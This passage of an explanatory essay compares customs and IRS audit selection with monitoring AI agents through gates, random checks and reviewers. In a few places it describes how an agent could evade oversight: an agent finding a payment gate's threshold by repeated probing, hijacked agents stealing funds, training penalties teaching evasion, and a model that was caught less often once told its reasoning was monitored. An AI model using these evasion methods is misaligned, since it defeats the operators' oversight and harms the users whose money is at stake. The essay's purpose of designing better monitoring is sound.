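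*Risk management systems*, by Laporte, reports that the more modern customs administrations concentrate their resources on checks after goods are released. Developing countries have been slower to make this change. *Inspecting less to inspect better*, which draws on Senegal's experience, finds that their selection methods depend heavily on officers' judgment, which is a weakness if some officers have reasons to favour certain importers. The rules also seldom change, so fraudsters can learn to avoid them. The study recommends statistical scoring instead. For example, an office could calculate how often past inspections found fraud for each importer, product and country of origin, combine these rates into a score, and update it every month.

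### Inspecting nearly everything

An office can inspect a large share of shipments without finding much of the fraud. At the port of Conakry in Guinea, 55% of declarations went to the red lane and 45% to the yellow lane, according to ASYCUDA (2022), so none passed unchecked. The risk team lacked the expertise to update the selection criteria regularly. The port then introduced "dynamic selectivity", which uses data analysis to pick out risky shipments. The new system still left only 4% of declarations unselected in the first month and 10% in the first quarter of 2022.

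Physical inspections may find little even when fraud is occurring. *The use of detailed statistical data in customs reform* reports that customs officers in Madagascar inspected almost all rice shipments but recorded very few offences. Rice was exempt from duty and value-added tax, and in 2014 its declared value per unit was far above world prices. The study takes this as evidence that importers were declaring highly taxed goods as rice or fertiliser, another exempt product, and estimates the lost tax at about $12 million.

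The inspection records alone would have suggested that rice was low-risk. The contrary evidence came from world prices, which neither the importers nor the inspectors controlled. Similarly, an operator whose reviewers approve almost every action needs outside evidence, such as bank records or customer complaints, before concluding that the actions are safe.

### How the IRS scores tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the resources to audit very few people. For tax year 2021, it audited 0.3% of filers (Sahadi, 2026, *What are your chances of being audited now that the IRS is using AI*). According to the IRS's *The Examination (Audit) Process*, a computer gives each return a Discriminant Function (DIF) score, which rates the potential for an audit to change the tax owed, based on experience with similar returns. A second score rates the potential for unreported income. Staff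 then screen the highest-scoring returns and choose some for audit.

The IRS calibrates the DIF score on random audits under its National Research Program. It groups all individual returns by characteristics such as income, draws a random sample from each group, and audits the sampled returns almost line by line. It then fits a formula to the results to find which entries distinguish returns that needed a significant correction from those that didn't.

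*IRS Return Selection* (2015), a report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces both routes to an audit. Its figures cover field audits by the IRS division for small businesses and the self-employed.

| Fiscal year 2013 | DIF route | Random route |
|---|---|---|
| Returns eligible | 1,552,714 above the score threshold | 144,874,882, all individual returns |
| Returns reviewed by staff | 151,836 | 14,687 |
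| Returns audited | 77,446 | 13,449 |

Staff audited about half of the returns they reviewed on the DIF route and 92% on the random route. The difference is deliberate, because staff can drop a high-scoring return if it doesn't look worth auditing, but they can drop a randomly drawn one only for reasons such as a death or natural disaster. If they could also drop randomly drawn returns that looked honest, the sample would no longer represent all taxpayers.

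The score's usefulness is disputed. TIGTA, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, found in 2019 that in most classes of return, audits of the highest-scoring returns did not bring in more tax than audits of lower-scoring ones. The IRS disagreed with TIGTA's recommendation to find out why and said that data from its National Research Program supported its models.

Both could be right. If staff audit a lower-scoring return only when something else about it looks suspicious, the lower-scoring returns they audit will be worse than most returns with those scores. The score could then work well across all returns but appear useless among the audited ones. The random audits are a fairer test because staff don't choose the returns.

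### What flagged cases can't show

Suppose a customs office receives 100,000 declarations, inspects the 5,000 with the highest scores and finds 500 false ones. Its hit rate, the share of inspections that find something, is 10%. Its detection rate, the share of all false declarations that it finds, cannot be calculated from the inspection records, because they would be the same whether the 95,000 cleared declarations included 50 false ones or 5,000.

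Suppose the office then inspects a random 1,000 of the cleared declarations and finds 10 false ones. It can estimate that about 950 of the 95,000 cleared declarations are false, and that it had caught about a third of all false declarations. Because the estimate rests on only 10 cases, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 500 to 1,750, and the detection rate from about 22% to 50%. Without the random inspections, the office could not estimate either figure.

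Retraining the score only on inspected cases can cause it to keep missing the same kinds of fraud. If a new kind of fraud gets low scores, officers don't inspect it, so the next version is trained without examples of it. This problem could affect the IRS as it relies more on AI. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) recommends using audit results to monitor and refine the selection models. Those results can reveal many false alarms, but the IRS also needs random audits to find what the models miss.

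But the random sample has shrunk. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the NRP covered about 45,000 returns in 2001, between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2007 to 2014, and 4,000 in 2021. Only 1,500 of the 2021 returns came from a sample in which every return had a chance of selection. AI models helped choose the other 2,500 because they seemed likely to need large corrections. If 1 in 2,000 returns used a certain tax scheme and every return had the same chance of selection, a sample of 1,500 would miss the scheme almost half the time. The IRS tries to reduce this problem by drawing more of the 1,500 from groups that could reveal new kinds of misreporting.

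### The rule of three

Random checks are informative even when they find nothing. If a share p of cleared cases is bad, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if n checks find no bad cases, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

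The earlier figure of about 12,000 clean checks to show that fewer than 1 in 4,000 actions are harmful comes from this rule. At twenty seconds each, those checks take 67 hours. If one of the 12,000 actions is harmful, the operator can claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 2,500. Getting back to 1 in 4,000 would take about 19,000 checks in total, with no further harmful action.

The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every bad case they check. If they recognise only half, the number of clean checks needed doubles to 24,000. If they do no better than Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, it rises to about 88,000. A few careful investigations may therefore provide better evidence than many quick approvals.

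Tax examiners also miss a great deal. According to GAO, the IRS compares what different examiners find on similar returns and estimates what the best examiner would have found on all of them. This adjustment raises the estimate of underreported individual income tax from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. The estimate for sole proprietors, who run unincorporated businesses alone, rises from $34 billion to $80 billion. The adjustment does not account for evasion that every examiner misses. In a pilot on returns with incomes above $30 million, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally found different issues than the usual examiners did.

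IRS officials told GAO that they can't easily test the adjustment, because they can't audit the same taxpayer twice. Operators of AI agents, however, can give the same transcripts to two reviewers who work separately. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 harmful actions, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%, so the second reviewer's 24 are probably about 60% of all the harmful actions, which puts the total at about 40. Together the reviewers found 36, so they probably missed about 4. This estimate is too low if some actions are hard for both reviewers to recognise, as may happen when both are language models.

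### How often to check

Economists have studied how much checking is worth its cost when only one side knows the facts. Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification applies, for example, to a farmer who borrows money and is the only one who sees the harvest. The lender must pay for an inspection to learn the harvest's size. If the repayment varied among harvests that the lender didn't inspect, the farmer would always report the one with the smallest repayment, so the repayment must be the same whenever there is no inspection. If the farmer claims that the harvest was too poor to make this payment, the lender inspects it. This arrangement resembles an ordinary loan, in which the lender investigates only when the borrower defaults.

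Townsend's lender checks the claims that would benefit the farmer. By the same principle, a gate can accept an agent's warning that a payment is risky but should verify the agent's claim that the user has approved the payment.

In the basic version of Townsend's model, the lender inspects a given claim either always or never. Mookherjee and Png showed in 1989 that, under their assumptions, random audits do better. Suppose an importer can avoid 1,000 in duty with a false declaration but, if caught, must pay the duty and a fine of 4,000. If customs inspects a share q of declarations, the importer's expected gain from lying is:

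(1 − q) × 1,000 − q × 4,000 = 1,000 − 5,000q

The gain is negative when q is above 20%, so an importer who cares only about the expected gain will be honest if customs inspects just over one declaration in five. With 100 such importers, at 50 per inspection, inspecting all of them costs 5,000, while inspecting 21 costs 1,050 and is still enough to deter lying. If inspectors find only half of the false declarations they examine, customs has to inspect more than 40%.

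Mookherjee and Png also found that an audited person found to be honest should receive a reward. The reward makes honesty more attractive without helping anyone who lies. Tax audits usually leave honest people worse off instead, since they lose time and may pay an accountant.

Randomness also makes selection harder to evade. Suppose a gate holds every payment above a fixed limit somewhere between 0 and 1,000. An agent that can keep trying different amounts can halve the range with each attempt and find the limit to within 1 after about ten. If the gate also holds a random 20% of smaller payments, no amount is certain to pass. PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026) reports that the IRS keeps its selection criteria secret so that tax evaders can't work around them. Random checks still work if evaders learn the criteria, even if they also know the rate of checking.

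### Why people pay when audits are rare

With an audit rate of 0.3%, the same calculation implies that a fine would have to exceed 332 times the unpaid tax to deter evasion, far more than any ordinary tax penalty. Yet Americans pay about 85% of the tax they owe voluntarily and on time. One important reason is that the IRS gets information from others. Employers report wages and banks report interest, and a computer compares these reports with each return. GAO gives IRS estimates of how much income people misreport, depending on what others report about it:

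| Information from employers, banks and others | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|
| Substantial, with tax withheld from the payment | 1% |
| Substantial, without withholding | 6% |
| Some | 15% |
| Little or none | 55% |

The kinds of income differ in other ways, so independent reports may not explain the whole gap. But they both expose false returns and discourage people from filing them. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a record that the agent can't edit, such as a payment service's own list of transactions. A gate or monitor can easily check the agent's report of every payment against that list. Unlike a fine, this check is useful even if nothing deters the agent, because it still finds discrepancies.

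### Combining targeted and random audits

Random audits take time that examiners could spend on suspicious returns. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration with the IRS, tests whether one set of audits can both collect unpaid tax and measure how much remains unpaid.

The researchers used NRP audits from 2006 to 2014, for which the correct tax was already known. Each year an algorithm could "audit" 600 of more than 10,000 returns. It received the results only after a year, much as in practice. It then had to estimate the average correction needed across all the returns. They repeated the test on 20 random subsets of the data.

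The simplest algorithm, greedy selection, selects for audit the returns with the largest predicted corrections. A second algorithm picks about a tenth of its audits at random and the rest by greedy selection. Both use their prediction models to estimate the average correction across all returns.

Henderson and colleagues also designed adaptive bin sampling, which groups returns by predicted risk, draws more often from the riskier groups, and picks at random within each group. Every return has a known chance of selection. To estimate the average, the method divides each result by that chance, so an audited return with a 1% chance of selection represents 100 similar returns.

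The same weighting would work for an agent's actions. Suppose a gate gives 100 of 10,000 actions a high score. Reviewers check all 100 and a random 1% of the other 9,900, which is 99 actions. If they find 20 harmful actions in the first group and 1 in the second, the 1 counts as 100, and the estimated total is 120. The estimate is right on average but unstable, since finding none in the second group would give 20 and finding two would give 220.

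Henderson and colleagues' results show the same instability:

| Method | Tax found | Audits that found less than $200 | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Greedy with some random audits | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |

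The three targeted methods found similar amounts of tax, with differences within the margin of error. If each year's pool held 10,000 returns, greedy selection audited 6% of them and found about 21% of the underreported tax. It also audited fewer people whose returns needed no real correction. But its estimate of the average was off by 16.4%, because a model that learns mostly from suspicious returns doesn't predict ordinary ones well.

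Henderson and colleagues consider estimates unacceptable for many public uses if they aren't guaranteed to be unbiased, and US agencies have had to meet legal standards for such estimates. For a single year, however, the typical error in the table, combining bias and spread, is about 10% for the greedy method with some random audits and 31% for adaptive bin sampling. The bias may matter more over many years, because random errors tend to cancel out but a constant bias doesn't. An operator checking this month whether a gate is getting worse might reasonably accept some bias, but an unbiased estimate with its margin of error would be better for a public claim about how rarely agents cause harm.

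They also tested an algorithm that favours returns whose outcomes are uncertain, since auditing those might improve later predictions. It audited more people with very high incomes than greedy selection did but found no more tax, probably because corrections to high incomes vary widely and auditing more of them doesn't make the next one much easier to predict. A gate that sends its most uncertain cases to a person could waste reviewers' time in the same way.

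### Who gets checked

Selection rules can place much of the burden on people who are cheap to audit. GAO found that 31% of the small-business division's mail audits in fiscal year 2014 concerned the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-income workers. A computer program picked most of these cases using rules about where children live and who can claim them. According to later GAO figures, the credit accounted for $28 billion of the $278 billion in underreported individual income tax, about a tenth, while sole proprietors' income accounted for $80 billion.

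The comparison is imperfect because the division also audits businesses in person. The IRS also had reason to examine the credit, which had an estimated error rate of 27%. But sending a letter about one child costs much less than visiting a business with poor records, so an authority that tries to complete as many audits as possible will tend to audit poorer people.

In Henderson and colleagues' tests, methods that found more tax also selected people with higher incomes for audit. Greedy selection chose returns with more total income when it used a modern machine-learning model than when it used a simple formula similar to the one behind the DIF score. Better predictions could raise more money and move audits away from poorer taxpayers, at least if the aim is to find the most unpaid tax.

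Staff may also disagree about what equal treatment means. The IRS commits to fairness in its mission statement, but GAO found that the agency hadn't defined the term for audit selection. In discussion groups, some staff said it was fair to ignore where a taxpayer lives. Others said they had to consider it, because an expense that looks excessive in one town may be normal in a more expensive city.

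An operator of AI agents faces a similar choice. If a gate treats every unfamiliar network address as risky, a team that works with many outside partners will wait for approval far more often than a team that works alone. The operator could use random checks to compare the share of harmless actions that the gate stops for each team. If that share is much higher for one team, giving the gate a list of that team's usual partners may reduce the delays without letting more harmful actions through.

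### When penalties don't deter

Inspecting only one importer in five is justified if importers fear the fine. Suppose that 100 hijacked agents each try to steal 1,000 and nothing deters them. A gate that checks a random 20% of the payments and recognises every theft it checks stops 20 of them, and the owner loses 80,000. The same inspection rate could prevent nearly all the losses if the agents responded to penalties as importers do. An operator should therefore not copy an audit rate from tax or customs without evidence that its agents respond to penalties.

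There are reasons to doubt that the prospect of being checked deters AI agents. A gate usually can't penalize an agent that has already been trained, and a penalty during training may teach the model to avoid detection rather than avoid causing harm. A warning could also backfire. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning, the monitor caught fewer of its attacks. Someone who hijacks an agent may fear punishment, but only if others can identify them.

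Random checks of cleared actions and comparisons with outside records measure what a gate misses, whether or not they deter anyone. Both still need updating when the model or the methods of attack change. Henderson and colleagues' test has the same limit, because it used old tax returns and didn't account for how taxpayers would respond to a new audit policy.

About half of the small-business division's field audits in fiscal year 2014 began because another audit led examiners to a related return. An operator of AI agents can follow such links much further than a tax examiner can, because thousands of sessions may run on the same model with the same instructions. If a random check finds that an agent has misread the refund policy, the operator can search every session for the same mistake, correct the instructions and reverse the refunds where that is still possible.
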